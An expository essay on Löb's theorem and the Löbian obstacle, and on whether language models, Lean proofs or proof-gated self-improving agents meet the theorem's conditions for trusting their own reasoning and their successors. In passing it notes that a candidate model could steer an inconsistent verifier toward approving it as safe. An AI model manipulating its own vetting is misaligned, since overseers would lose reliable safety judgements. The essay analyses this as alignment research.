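# Löb's theorem and whether language models can trust their own reasoning and their successors

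## Löb's theorem, the obstacle, and three ways a language model relies on itself

Löb's theorem limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Roughly, a consistent system can prove "if this system proves P, then P is true" only for those P that it already proves. The German mathematician Martin Löb proved the theorem in 1955, following Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, as an essay in *Inference* recounts. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied it to artificial agents that can rewrite themselves, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They argued that an agent that acts only on proof cannot prove that a later agent using the same theory reasons soundly, even if the later agent is an exact copy. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley lists the paper as a draft.

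Language models now write out their reasoning, check it, reuse it and help build other models. So a version of the same question applies to them: on what grounds can a model rely on its own conclusion, or that of a very similar system, without redoing the work? Whether Löb's theorem applies here depends on exactly what the theorem requires, so the mathematics comes first.

### Theories, proofs and the reflection schema

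A formal theory has a precise language, a set of axioms that a computer can recognise, and rules for deriving one statement from others. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms cover counting, addition, multiplication and proof by induction. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule. A short program can check a proof in PA line by line.

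Gödel found a way to code statements and proofs as whole numbers, much as a computer stores a program as a string of zeros and ones. This coding turns "there is a proof of P in PA" into a claim that a number with certain properties exists, which PA can express. The formula expressing this claim is called the provability predicate and is usually abbreviated □P. The difference between □P and P is important. Even if P is about prime numbers or, with suitable axioms, a robot arm, □P means only that a certain list of symbols exists.

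A theory is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property, since a theory can prove something false without ever contradicting itself. PA has no single sentence that expresses its own soundness, because no consistent theory of arithmetic can define truth for its own language. The usual substitute is an infinite list, with one entry for each statement P:

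□P → P ("if the theory proves P, then P").

This list is the reflection schema. Anyone who relies on PA accepts every entry on it, usually without noticing.

Simple sums show how much the entries differ. PA proves 2+2=4, so it also proves "if 2+2=4 is provable, then 2+2=4", because the second half already holds. PA refutes 2+2=5, so "if 2+2=5 is provable, then 2+2=5" is logically equivalent to "2+2=5 is not provable". Patrick LaVictoire's *An Introduction to Loeb's Theorem in MIRI Research* points out this equivalence, which means the conditional asserts that PA is consistent. Mathematicians have tried since 1742 to settle Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Anyone who uses PA would agree that if the conjecture is provable in PA, then it is true. But PA proves that conditional only if it proves the conjecture itself.

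### The theorem and its proof

Löb's theorem applies to any theory T that contains basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list. If T proves □P → P, then T proves P. The Open Logic Project's textbook also gives the contrapositive, that if T does not prove P, then T does not prove □P → P.

The proof draws on very little about T. It needs a way of building self-referring sentences, which basic arithmetic supplies, and it needs the provability predicate to meet what logicians call the derivability conditions:

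1. If T proves A, then T proves □A.
2. T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
3. T proves □A → □□A.

Condition 1 holds because a proof is a finite object, and T can carry out the computation that checks it. Condition 2 holds because a proof of A and a proof of "A implies B" can be combined into a proof of B. Condition 3 is condition 1 as a statement that T itself proves. The conditions do not include □A → A.

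The Open Logic Project introduces the proof with a joke argument that Santa Claus exists. Let X be the sentence "If X is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose X is true. Then its content holds, so if X is true, Santa Claus exists. We supposed that X is true, so he exists. This proves that if X is true, Santa Claus exists, which is X itself. So X is true without the supposition, and Santa Claus exists.

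The problem is the word "true", which T cannot define for its own sentences. Löb's proof uses "provable" instead. For any statement P, there is a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". The argument then runs as follows.

1. T proves L → (□L → P), by the choice of L.
2. T proves □(L → (□L → P)), by condition 1.
3. T proves □L → □(□L → P), by condition 2.
4. T proves □L → (□□L → □P), by condition 2 again.
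5. T proves □L → □□L, by condition 3.
6. So T proves □L → □P, from lines 4 and 5.
7. Now assume that T proves □P → P. With line 6, T proves □L → P.
8. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
9. By condition 1, T proves □L.
10. From lines 7 and 9, T proves P.

Everything up to line 6 holds for any sentence P, including "Santa Claus exists", and is harmless because it ends in □P rather than P. The joke version used the word "true" to get from □P to P without a further assumption. Here that step needs the assumption in line 7, and the rest follows mechanically. A theory therefore cannot prove the instance of the reflection schema for P while leaving P undecided.

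Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem where P is 0=1. "T is consistent" means that 0=1 is not provable in T, which is equivalent to □(0=1) → 0=1. If T proves this implication, then by Löb's theorem T also proves 0=1, so T is inconsistent.

None of this is a reason to doubt T. Nearly every mathematician thinks PA is sound, and the theorem is no evidence against that. The lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* point out that an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency, so a theory's proof of its own consistency would be no evidence that it is consistent. A mathematician looking for reassurance therefore loses little by not having such a proof. The loss does matter to an agent that needs □P → P as a working step in a proof rather than as reassurance.

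The theorem as stated also doesn't account for the limited memory and speed of real machines, which restrict how long a proof search can run. These limits help less in avoiding the obstacle than one might hope, because Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of the theorem for reasoners with bounded resources.

### From the theorem to the obstacle

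Logicians had long known that a theory cannot prove its own soundness. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) reads Yudkowsky and Herreshoff as adding that this limit is a more serious problem for a machine that needs a proof before it may act.

Suppose an agent reasons in a theory T and has a goal G. It performs an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action leads to G. One available action is to build a successor, meaning a later system that the agent constructs, modifies or approves. The successor also reasons in T and follows the same rule. To build it, the parent must prove that doing so leads to G. The natural argument goes like this.

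1. The parent reads the successor's code and proves in T: for every action b, if the successor performs b, then T proves "b leads to G". This part is unproblematic, since it describes a program that will not move until its proof checker accepts.
2. What the parent needs is a different statement: for every action b, if the successor performs b, then b leads to G.
3. To get from one to the other, the parent needs T to prove, for the actions in question, "if T proves that b leads to G, then b leads to G". That is an instance of the reflection schema.
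4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this instance only if T proves that b leads to G.
5. So the argument goes through only for actions that T can show to lead to G without any mention of the successor, and the parent has to find those proofs itself.

Checking each of a successor's actions in advance would defeat the main purpose of building one, which is to have something that notices what the parent would have missed. Arbital's page on *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they had good reason to believe it was trying to win because they knew how it searched game trees. Such reasoning is about all the moves a system might make, not any particular one. The theory of self-modifying agents makes this a rule, so the parent may refer to a successor's actions only inside quantifiers such as "for every b".

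Löb's theorem is a greater obstacle under that rule. If T proves "for every b, if it is provable that b leads to G, then b leads to G", then T also proves "every b leads to G". The parent would therefore have to show that every action available to the successor, even a foolish one, achieves the goal, and the successor's proof checking would then serve no purpose.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) restates the obstacle for a more concrete design. The agent has a fallback policy, such as "do nothing", and a clever component called the suggester, which is not assumed to be trustworthy. The suggester proposes an action together with a formal proof that its expected utility is at least that of the fallback. If a checker finds the proof valid, the agent takes the action, and otherwise it follows the fallback. The designers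 have a convincing argument for building this agent: either it does what the fallback would have done, or T proves that it is doing at least as well, and T's theorems are true. But when the agent considers a rewrite of itself that preserves the design, it cannot repeat this argument, because the truth of T's theorems is the one premise T does not prove. If T did prove this premise for its own proofs, it would also prove that no action is worse than the new fallback policy.

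Fallenstein and Soares grant that formal logic is not a realistic tool for reasoning about the physical world. They defend the model on the grounds that logic is the natural tool for reasoning about source code, and that a self-improving system would probably use it whenever it needed very high confidence in some property of its next version. The claim about source code is hard to dispute, but the claim about self-improving systems is a guess about future engineering, and much of the defence depends on it.

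Adding the missing premise as an axiom does not work, because a theory that contains the reflection schema for itself is inconsistent by the argument above. Fallenstein and Soares show what the inconsistency would look like in practice with an example they call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a certain button pressed and does not care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later. It reasons: "If I wait, then next time either I press the button, or I have found a proof that it gets pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so waiting is fine." It reasons the same way at every later moment, so the button is never pressed. An agent built on ordinary set theory does press the button, because the obstacle prevents it from inferring that the button will be pressed from the fact that it will have found a proof. On this view the obstacle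 is partly a safety feature. Any repair that lets an agent accept its successor's proofs also has to avoid the paradox, and Fallenstein and Soares note that the informal version needs no formal logic, only enough trust in the successor's reasoning.

### The descending ladder

If T is consistent, Löb's theorem prevents it from proving its own soundness. T also cannot prove that a successor's stronger theory is sound, because that proof would cover T's own theorems too. The argument does work for a while if each successor uses a weaker theory than its predecessor.

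Let T₀ be PA, let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom "T₀ is consistent", let T₂ be T₁ plus "T₁ is consistent", and so on. Each theory after T₀ proves the consistency of the previous one but not its own, so the construction doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem. Consistency is enough for an important class of goals, those of the form "at no time step does the tank overflow", where a computation can settle each step. Suppose T₀ proves that the tank never overflows. If the tank did overflow at some step, T₀ could also prove that by computing up to that step, and so T₀ would be inconsistent. T₁ has the consistency of T₀ as an axiom, so it proves "if T₀ proves the tank never overflows, then it never does", which is the instance of the schema that the parent was missing.

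For goals with a more complicated logical form, adding a consistency statement is not enough, and each theory has to add the whole reflection schema for the theory below it. Fallenstein and Soares describe this sequence of theories, with the standard axioms of set theory as T₀. An agent using T₇ can approve a successor using T₆, which can approve one using T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and cannot approve any successor by the same argument.

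| Agent's theory | Successor it can approve | Rewrites left |
|---|---|---|
| T₇ | one that uses T₆ | 7 |
| T₆ | one that uses T₅ | 6 |
| … | … | … |
| T₁ | one that uses T₀ | 1 |
| T₀ | none by this argument | 0 |

Starting with a higher theory only postpones the end. All the finitely numbered theories can be combined into one that justifies trust in each of them, but an agent using it must still choose a particular level for its successor, such as T₁₀₀ or T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, and only finitely many steps remain from there. The same holds for theories higher still, because logicians index them by ordinal numbers and every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

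The descent also loses real mathematical theorems. On the richer ladder over PA, T₁ proves that every Goodstein sequence (a sequence of whole numbers that typically grows enormous first) eventually falls to zero. PA cannot prove this. So an agent that tries to improve itself produces descendants that can each prove less than their parent. Fallenstein and Soares call the ladder unsatisfactory and discuss a proof-based construction in which the indices rise instead of falling, but it covers only some statements.

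### Three ways a language model relies on itself

The connection between Löb's theorem and software that does no formal logic is not obvious. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces LaVictoire's note, traces it to a basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world it reasons about. Language models do this all the time, since the text they write becomes part of their input.

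A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To produce text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that the model writes before its answer. The network takes the whole text as input at each step, so this reasoning can affect everything the model writes afterward. A verifier model is a language model that judges a solution, or a single step of one, by returning a score or a verdict. It may be a separately trained network or the same model that wrote the solution, run with a different instruction.

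None of these is a proof system, and nothing so far shows that the theorem applies to them. But the formal picture helps distinguish three kinds of reliance that are often all called "trust." They differ in how much of the reflection schema an agent in the corresponding formal situation would need.

When a model rereads reasoning it has just written, its formal counterpart is an agent with a complete proof in front of it. That agent needs no part of the schema, because it can check each line and so prove P itself, not merely □P. Löb's theorem is therefore no obstacle to rereading. If such checking fails, it fails because it misses mistakes. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu et al., 2025) reports something like this in very small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour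 earns reward, made the models reflect often and raised their scores on familiar kinds of problem, but it did not faithfully reduce their verification errors. This shows that a model can check its work often without checking it well, though models that small are weak evidence about large ones.

A model relies on itself differently when it builds on its earlier output without going through it again. In a long task, it may work from a summary of what it did an hour before, or from a lesson it wrote down after a failed attempt, with the original working no longer in its input. This is self-trust as the term is used here, which means treating one's own earlier or later conclusions as evidence for what they assert, without redoing the reasoning. Weaver describes two similar cases in formal systems. In the first, a machine builds an assistant that reasons in the same system, and the assistant reports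 that it has proved A. The machine may know that the assistant reasons correctly within that system, but it learns only that A is provable. It must still get the proof and check it line by line, even though it already knows the proof will pass. In the second, the machine has a short proof that a proof of A exists, but it cannot act on A until it has written out the proof of A, which may be astronomically long.

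In both situations, the agent is missing one instance of the schema, for a statement whose proof exists somewhere. Without it, the agent has to redo the computation, which may be trivial or infeasible in practice. Weaver also observes that both difficulties disappear if the machine's rules are changed so that a proof that A is provable permits whatever a proof of A would permit, which is roughly what people do when they reuse a lemma from their own notebooks.

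The full 2013 obstacle applies to the remaining kind of reliance, in which a model vets a successor. A model might approve an edit to the code that runs it, select the training data for the next model, or decide whether a candidate is fit to replace it. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that self-improving agents, which are meant to adapt from experience with little or no human input, are moving from research prototypes into deployed systems. Some coding agents use one program to edit another that does the work, while others edit their own entire code base.

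In Abram Demski's project description *Seeking Collaborators*, a predecessor decides whether to modify a successor, which is often itself at a later time. A set of properties "tiles" if its presence in both agents guarantees that no modification will alter it. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* equates trust, in the purely logical setting, with a formal proof that whatever the later agents conclude will be true. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) treat that setting as the subject's historical starting point and work instead with agents that maximise expected utility. They note that Stuart Armstrong had already argued in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not arise for such agents.

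An agent that insists on proof needs the schema for a whole range of statements at once to vet a successor, and Weaver's relaxed rule no longer helps. He gives an example in which the machine proves that every instance of a claim is provable but cannot prove the claim itself. Let A(n) be "the number n does not code a proof of 0=1". For any given n, if n codes no such proof, a finite computation confirms it. If n does code one, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). So the theory proves "for every n, A(n) is provable". It does not prove "for every n, A(n)", because that would be proving its own consistency, and extra computing time doesn't change this. A parent in the same position can establish that everything its successor does will come with a proof, but cannot conclude that it will all be right. Nor can the parent check those proofs line by line, as it could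 with its own earlier work, because the successor has not written any when the parent has to approve it.

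## Which language-model set-ups meet the theorem's conditions

Löb's theorem applies to anything that meets its premises, whatever it is made of. Whether a language model meets them depends mostly on how people use the model, and on what counts as the model accepting a claim. The Löbian obstacle needs four things:

1. A theory. There are fixed axioms and rules that a computer can list, and they include basic arithmetic.
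2. Closure. Anything that follows from accepted statements by the rules is accepted too.
3. The derivability conditions. They hold with "accepts" in place of "proves".
4. Trust as proof. Before the agent relies on a conclusion or a successor, the theory has to prove the matching instances of the reflection schema.

Items 1 to 3 are enough for Löb's theorem to apply. Item 4 is a design decision that makes the theorem a problem for an agent.

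### Free-text reasoning

For a model that reasons in ordinary English, □P can mean "the model accepts P". We could say the model accepts P if it answers yes with probability above one half when a fixed prompt asks whether P is true. Self-reference is easy in English, since anyone can type "if you accept this sentence, then Santa Claus exists" into a prompt.

Closure fails. A model can accept A, accept that A implies B, and still reject B because the wording of B misleads it. Better training might cure that, but there is also a mathematical reason. Under the definition above, a computer can always settle whether the model accepts P, by running the network and reading off the probability. A classical result that goes back to Alonzo Church in 1936 says that no program that always halts can decide which statements follow from a consistent theory containing basic arithmetic. So the statements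 the model accepts cannot form such a theory, however good the model is. (A real model also has a limit on the length of its input, so it accepts only finitely many statements, and no closed theory is finite.)

A broader definition that counts everything the model might assert after any amount of reasoning doesn't help much. Given unlimited attempts, a program that picks words at random according to the model's probabilities will produce almost any sentence and its negation.

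It is also doubtful that language models meet the derivability conditions. The first would require that whenever a model accepts A, it also accepts "I accept A", so the model would have to predict its own verdicts perfectly. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews experiments on how well models describe and simulate themselves. It concludes that current models show only "quasi-introspection", and that the evidence does not establish complete introspection in the paper's formal sense. That standard is more demanding than the derivability conditions, since it concerns a model's access to its own workings and not just to its verdicts, but partial self-knowledge still isn't enough for a condition that allows no exceptions.

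Language models don't meet the condition that trust takes the form of a proof, because a model continues from its earlier text without first proving that the text is reliable.

A free-text model can therefore say things that PA cannot prove, such as "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true". Löb's theorem limits what PA proves, not what others say about PA. But the model is exempt from the theorem only because it lacks the properties that make a proof system worth trusting.

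### Proofs that Lean checks

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language. A component called the kernel checks every step. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to study programs that read one another's source code and act on what they can prove about each other. The researchers designed the definitions and statements, and agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean over about two months. Nobody had to trust the agents, because the kernel checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it.

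Lean's logic has fixed rules, contains arithmetic, is closed under deduction and meets the derivability conditions. So Löb's theorem holds for it, and if Lean's logic is consistent, it cannot prove its own soundness. This causes no trouble because the user can trust P on the basis of a complete proof that the kernel has checked, without needing Lean to prove "if Lean proves P, then P".

Some things still have to be taken on trust. Duclaux and colleagues list Lean's three standard axioms, an existing library of formal logic, and ten definitions of their own, and one can add the kernel's code and the machine that runs it. The definitions probably deserve the most suspicion, because the kernel can check whether a proof establishes a statement but not whether the statement means what its author intended. If a model writes both the statement and the proof, the kernel could accept a valid proof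 of the wrong statement.

The programs in the same project search for proofs in PA extended with two symbols for a player's possible actions and an axiom about them. The project includes a Lean proof that this system is sound. Löb's theorem allows such a proof because Lean's logic is stronger than PA. There is no such proof of Lean's own soundness inside Lean, and people trust Lean because of ordinary evidence, such as inspection of its kernel and long use.

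Löb's theorem becomes more relevant if a model deletes its proof files to save space and keeps only a log of the statements the kernel accepted. To use a logged statement P later, the model has to infer P from "the kernel accepted P". Lean cannot justify that inference for every P. The model or its operator can still make it on the grounds that the kernel has been reliable, but they would be relying on a judgement about the software, not a theorem of Lean.

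### A successor installed only on a proof

Another set-up is a system that installs a successor only after proving, in its own theory, that the successor is safe. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a well-known design of this type. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a machine that may rewrite any part of its own code if it can formally prove that the change is beneficial.

A system that installs a successor only when it has a formal proof meets the fixed-theory, closure and derivability conditions, because its installation rule refers to proofs in a formal system. It also meets the trust-as-proof condition whenever the successor's safety depends on the successor's own later proofs. A language model could search for the proofs, and reason informally as it does so, but the theorem would still apply to the whole system because the installation rule accepts only formal proofs.

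The obstacle arises when a safety claim depends on the successor's later proofs, as in "whatever this successor decides to do will be safe, because it acts only on proofs of safety". Suppose instead that the claim is "this program never sends more than 12 volts to the motor", and a simple filter blocks every command above 12 volts. If the successor cannot alter the filter, the parent can prove the claim from the filter's code, whatever the successor's reasoning is like, and needs no instance of the reflection schema.

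| Premise | Free-text chain of thought | Proofs that Lean checks | Successor installed only on a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed theory with arithmetic | no | yes | yes |
| Closure under deduction | no | yes | yes |
| Derivability conditions | not shown, and unlikely | yes | yes |
| Trust as proof | no | no, the proof itself is available | yes, if safety depends on the successor's own proofs |

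Only the set-up in the last column meets all four conditions, and very few systems in use seem to fit it. According to Zhang and colleagues, practical self-improving systems have replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical tests. Some estimate how well a whole line of descendants will do. Others run the modified program on an external benchmark and keep it if the score is good. Löb's theorem is not among the many reasons a benchmark score can mislead.

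### "Models are finite" and "models are inconsistent"

Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, so the fact that real models are finite is only a weak reason to think the theorem doesn't apply to them.

Critch measures the length of a proof in characters, like the size of a text file. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. Suppose the system proves:

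for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k).

Then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. As in the original theorem, if a system can prove that a claim is true whenever it has a proof of it, then it can prove the claim itself, except perhaps for small k.

The theorem makes modest assumptions about the proof system, which must be able to represent every computable function, write the number k in roughly log k symbols (as binary notation does), and allow abbreviations. If A has a proof of k characters, then the statement "A has a proof of k characters" must have a proof of at most E(k) characters, for some computable function E, and the system must be able to prove that this holds in general. The function f must grow faster than E applied to any multiple of log k. Critch estimates that E(k) is roughly proportional to k for practical theorem provers,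 in which case f only has to grow faster than log k.

Critch illustrates the result with FairBot, a program that plays a game in which each player either cooperates or defects. FairBot reads its opponent's source code and searches for a proof, up to a length limit set by k, that the opponent will cooperate. If it finds one it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. It is an ordinary program that always halts. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other when k is large enough. To prove this, let p(k) be the statement "FairBot cooperates with its copy when the limit is set by k". By the program's design, a short enough proof of p(k) makes p(k) true, and the system can prove this for every k. The bounded version of Löb's theorem then implies that p(k) holds for all large k. The result is surprising because each copy seems to wait for the other, which would make both searches fail. Critch reports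 asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists for the outcome, and none got it right at first without a hint.

The argument from finiteness is partly right. For a particular statement P and limit k, a system can often prove "if P has a proof of at most k characters, then P" without proving P. It checks every text of at most k characters, finds no proof of P, and so refutes the "if" part. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a proof that such a search fails may itself be longer than k characters. No computer could check every text of even a hundred characters, either. Brute force can therefore justify trust only for tiny limits, and a single argument covering every limit falls under Critch's theorem.

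None of this makes the theorem apply to free-text reasoning. Critch's reasoners are proof systems with a length limit. A chain of thought is also limited in length, but the theorem doesn't apply to it mainly because it isn't a proof system.

The other quick argument, that language models escape the theorem because they contradict themselves, is true in a sense. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including the whole reflection schema. But it also proves that every successor is safe and that every successor is dangerous, so its approval of a successor carries no information.

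Real models don't draw every conclusion that follows from what they accept, so a model can contradict itself about the date of a battle and still do arithmetic correctly. The theorem doesn't constrain a model that is inconsistent in this way, but a milder problem remains, because inconsistency makes the model's endorsements less reliable. If one line of reasoning can lead it to "this candidate is safe" and another to "this candidate is unsafe", its verdict depends on which line it happens to follow. Anyone who can influence the prompt, including the candidate, might choose the line.

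### Papers that apply the theorem to AI

Claims that Löb's theorem limits language models usually assume the theorem's premises without showing that they hold. In *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*, Majumdar (2026) considers a sequence of ever larger generative systems, each with a "reasoning component" that is a formal theory. Majumdar assumes that each theory is consistent, contains enough arithmetic and has axioms that a computer can list. It follows that no system in the sequence can certify the whole reflection schema for itself. But the paper gives no reason to think any actual model has such a component, and the assumption of consistency is hard to reconcile with how models behave.

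Majumdar also draws a stronger conclusion that doesn't follow even if the assumptions hold. For each system, he takes a sentence that the system's theory can neither prove nor refute, and infers that the system cannot solve the task of settling that sentence. But he defines the solved tasks as those for which the system produces a valid solution, and the tasks its theory settles are only a subset of these. The system can therefore solve the task even though its theory leaves the sentence undecided. This matters particularly for language models, which often give correct answers without proving them.

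Alpay and Alakkad (2025), in *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency*, apply the theorem to a policy that decides which claims to endorse, such as "this model is safe". They argue that the policy will end up endorsing a claim if it can prove "if I endorse this claim, then the claim is true". They warn that someone could exploit this with a risky claim that becomes true once the policy endorses it.

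As stated, the result is Löb's theorem with "endorses" in place of "proves". It needs the derivability conditions to hold for endorsement, which the paper calls "a plausible assumption" if the policy's reasoning is sound and representable. The assumption is less plausible for the things people call policies. A safety board can endorse two reports without endorsing everything that follows from them together, and a classifier that outputs "approve" does not evaluate claims about its own approvals. The printed proof is also invalid. It derives "if the policy endorses the claim, then the policy endorses the claim", which is true of any claim, and concludes that the policy endorses it. A correct proof needs a self-referring sentence, like the sentence L in Löb's argument, and the printed one has none. The theorem is still true because Löb had already proved it, but the paper adds no evidence that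 it describes real policies.

Zhang and colleagues separate their mathematics more clearly from claims about language models. They start from Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in computability theory which guarantees that there are programs that can use their own source code. They then construct self-improving programs and prove results about them. These programs meet the premises because the researchers built them to. The researchers state that the construction does not show that current language models contain any such mechanism.

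### Remedies that keep the demand for proof

A designer who wants successors to come with proofs can change the logic or the rule for acting on it. Weaver does both. The theory gains a predicate, "assertible", which means roughly that a perfect justification for the statement exists. One can infer "A is assertible" from A in this theory, but there is no general principle for the reverse inference. The theory also has a rule that if A(n) is assertible for every n, then "for every n, A(n)" is assertible. The enlarged theory proves that all its theorems are assertible and that its consistency is assertible. The agent then gets one extra rule, under which "A is assertible" permits whatever A permits. This covers the machine that could prove that every instance of a claim is provable but could not prove the claim itself.

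This approach has considerable drawbacks. Statements about assertibility have to follow intuitionistic logic, in which "A or not A" does not hold automatically. Adding that law back, or adding the general principle that assertible statements are true, brings back the paradoxes. The original theory must also be sound, not just consistent. Weaver's example is PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". This theory is consistent, but its enlarged version proves that 0=1 is assertible, so an agent following the extra rule could do whatever 0=1 permits. The designers therefore still have to assume that the original theory is sound, which the agent could not prove.

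The extra rule is enough for an assistant that only proves theorems. Weaver suggests keeping a successor to that role, which for a self-modifying machine could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. Successors that act on their own are harder to handle. Weaver lets an agent act when it can prove that success is assertible, or that it is assertible that success is assertible, and so on to some depth. Vouching for a successor uses up one layer, so each agent needs a depth one greater than its successor's. With ordinary whole numbers, the layers run out, as the descending ladder of theories does. Weaver therefore adds an endless series of new symbols κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, ..., with the axioms κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on. No ordinary whole numbers satisfy all these axioms at once, but some satisfy any finite set of them, which is enough for consistency. The first agent's depth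 then behaves like an unspecified, very large number. Weaver admits that this is nonstandard and doubts that the problem as posed has a standard solution. An engineer might reasonably ask what the proof guarantees when nobody can specify the depth.

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a simpler proposal. An agent that uses a logic L must already believe that L's theorems are true of the world, or it would have no reason to act on them. The post proposes that the agent keep this belief outside L, as a belief about how L's symbols relate to the world, and never make it an axiom. The agent can then accept a proof in L from any source, including a successor, for the same reason that it accepts its own.

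If the outside belief that L is sound never affects the agent's decisions, the agent behaves exactly as before and still cannot approve the successor. If the belief does affect them, the agent in effect reasons in a stronger theory, L plus "L is sound". It can then trust agents that use L, but not agents that use the stronger theory, including itself.

For one generation, the successor's beliefs don't matter as long as it acts only on proofs in L. But when it considers building a successor of its own, it runs into the original obstacle if it uses only L. If it uses the outside belief instead, it is no longer acting only on proofs in L, so the first agent's reason for trusting it no longer applies.

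A person or a language model using Lean can trust the kernel for reasons that are not theorems of Lean, and doesn't need to prove those reasons in Lean. This outside belief is enough unless the agent must also prove that its successors will be right to hold the same belief.

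## Beliefs about one's own beliefs: what probability theory permits

Most people who rely on Lean's kernel aren't certain that it has no bugs, but they think it very unlikely that a bug has let a false theorem through, and they act on that. An agent could rely on its own conclusions in the same way, giving them a high probability without a proof that its reasoning is sound. But self-reference causes problems for probability as well as for truth and proof, so it isn't obvious that an agent can consistently hold such beliefs about itself.

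### A probability function inside its own language

Let Pr be a function that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language that includes arithmetic. Pr is coherent if theorems get probability 1, contradictions get 0, and Pr(A) always equals Pr(A and B) + Pr(A and not B). Suppose the language also has a symbol for Pr, so that some sentences are about the probabilities of sentences. Ideally, Pr would describe its own values exactly, so that if Pr(A) = 0.7, the sentence "Pr(A) = 0.7" would get probability 1.

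No coherent probability function Pr can assign probability 1 to every true statement about its own probabilities and 0 to every false one. In arithmetic, we can construct a sentence G that is equivalent to "Pr(G) is below 0.7". If Pr(G) is below 0.7, that statement is true, so Pr must assign it, and therefore G, probability 1, which is a contradiction. If Pr(G) is 0.7 or more, the statement is false, so Pr must assign G probability 0, which is also a contradiction.

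Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a slightly weaker requirement that a coherent function can meet. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) introduced their result, which became known under the title *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. Their reflection principle, which is separate from the reflection schema for proofs, is:

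if a < Pr(A) < b, then Pr("a < Pr(A) < b") = 1,

for every sentence A and all rational numbers a and b. So Pr can be certain of its own values to any number of decimal places, though it may not know them exactly. The sentence G shows why the inequalities have to be strict.

1. Suppose Pr(G) < 0.7. By the principle, "Pr(G) is below 0.7" gets probability 1. That sentence is equivalent to G, so Pr(G) = 1, a contradiction.
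2. Suppose Pr(G) > 0.7. By the principle, "Pr(G) is above 0.7" gets probability 1. So G gets probability 0, again a contradiction.
3. That leaves Pr(G) = 0.7. The principle now gives probability 1 to "Pr(G) is between 0.69 and 0.71", to "Pr(G) is between 0.6999 and 0.7001", and so on. It never settles whether Pr(G) is below 0.7, because every interval it covers extends a little to both sides. Pr can give 0.7 to "below" and 0.3 to "not below", which is consistent with Pr(G) = 0.7.

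If the principle used ≤ instead of <, it would also cover the interval that starts at exactly 0.7. Pr would then assign probability 1 to the statement that Pr(G) is not below 0.7, and therefore probability 0 to G, so the contradiction would return.

The loss of exactness seems small. Programmers accept something similar when they avoid testing whether two rounded decimals are exactly equal. In the passage that MIRI quotes, the researchers say that an expressive language can contain its own probability function, although a classical theorem shows that it can't contain its own truth predicate. They argue that little is lost by using probability in place of truth, because people already have to treat most meaningful claims as more or less probable.

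### What the construction costs

Nobody can compute Pr, which is the largest drawback. The 2013 proof uses a fixed-point theorem to show that a suitable function exists, but it does not give a way to find the function's values. Yudkowsky's announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, acknowledges this and does not claim that the result resolves the Löbian obstacle.

*Is logic epistemically appropriate?* points out that no computable probability distribution can be coherent with respect to first-order logic, the logic in which PA is written. A better proof therefore would not help. When the axioms of PA have probability 1, a relative of the liar sentence shows that the distribution cannot be computable. Suppose a program always halts and outputs Pr(A) to within 0.1 for any sentence A. Let D be a sentence equivalent to "the program's output on D is below 0.5". Since the program halts,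 tracing its steps in PA either proves or refutes D. If the output is below 0.5, PA proves D, so Pr(D) = 1 and the output should be at least 0.9. If the output is 0.5 or more, PA refutes D, so Pr(D) = 0 and the output should be at most 0.1. The output is wrong in both cases, so no such program exists.

The sentence G avoids this problem only because Pr is not computable, so no calculation inside the theory can determine whether Pr(G) is below 0.7. A language model runs on a computer, so its probabilities are computable and cannot be coherent in this sense.

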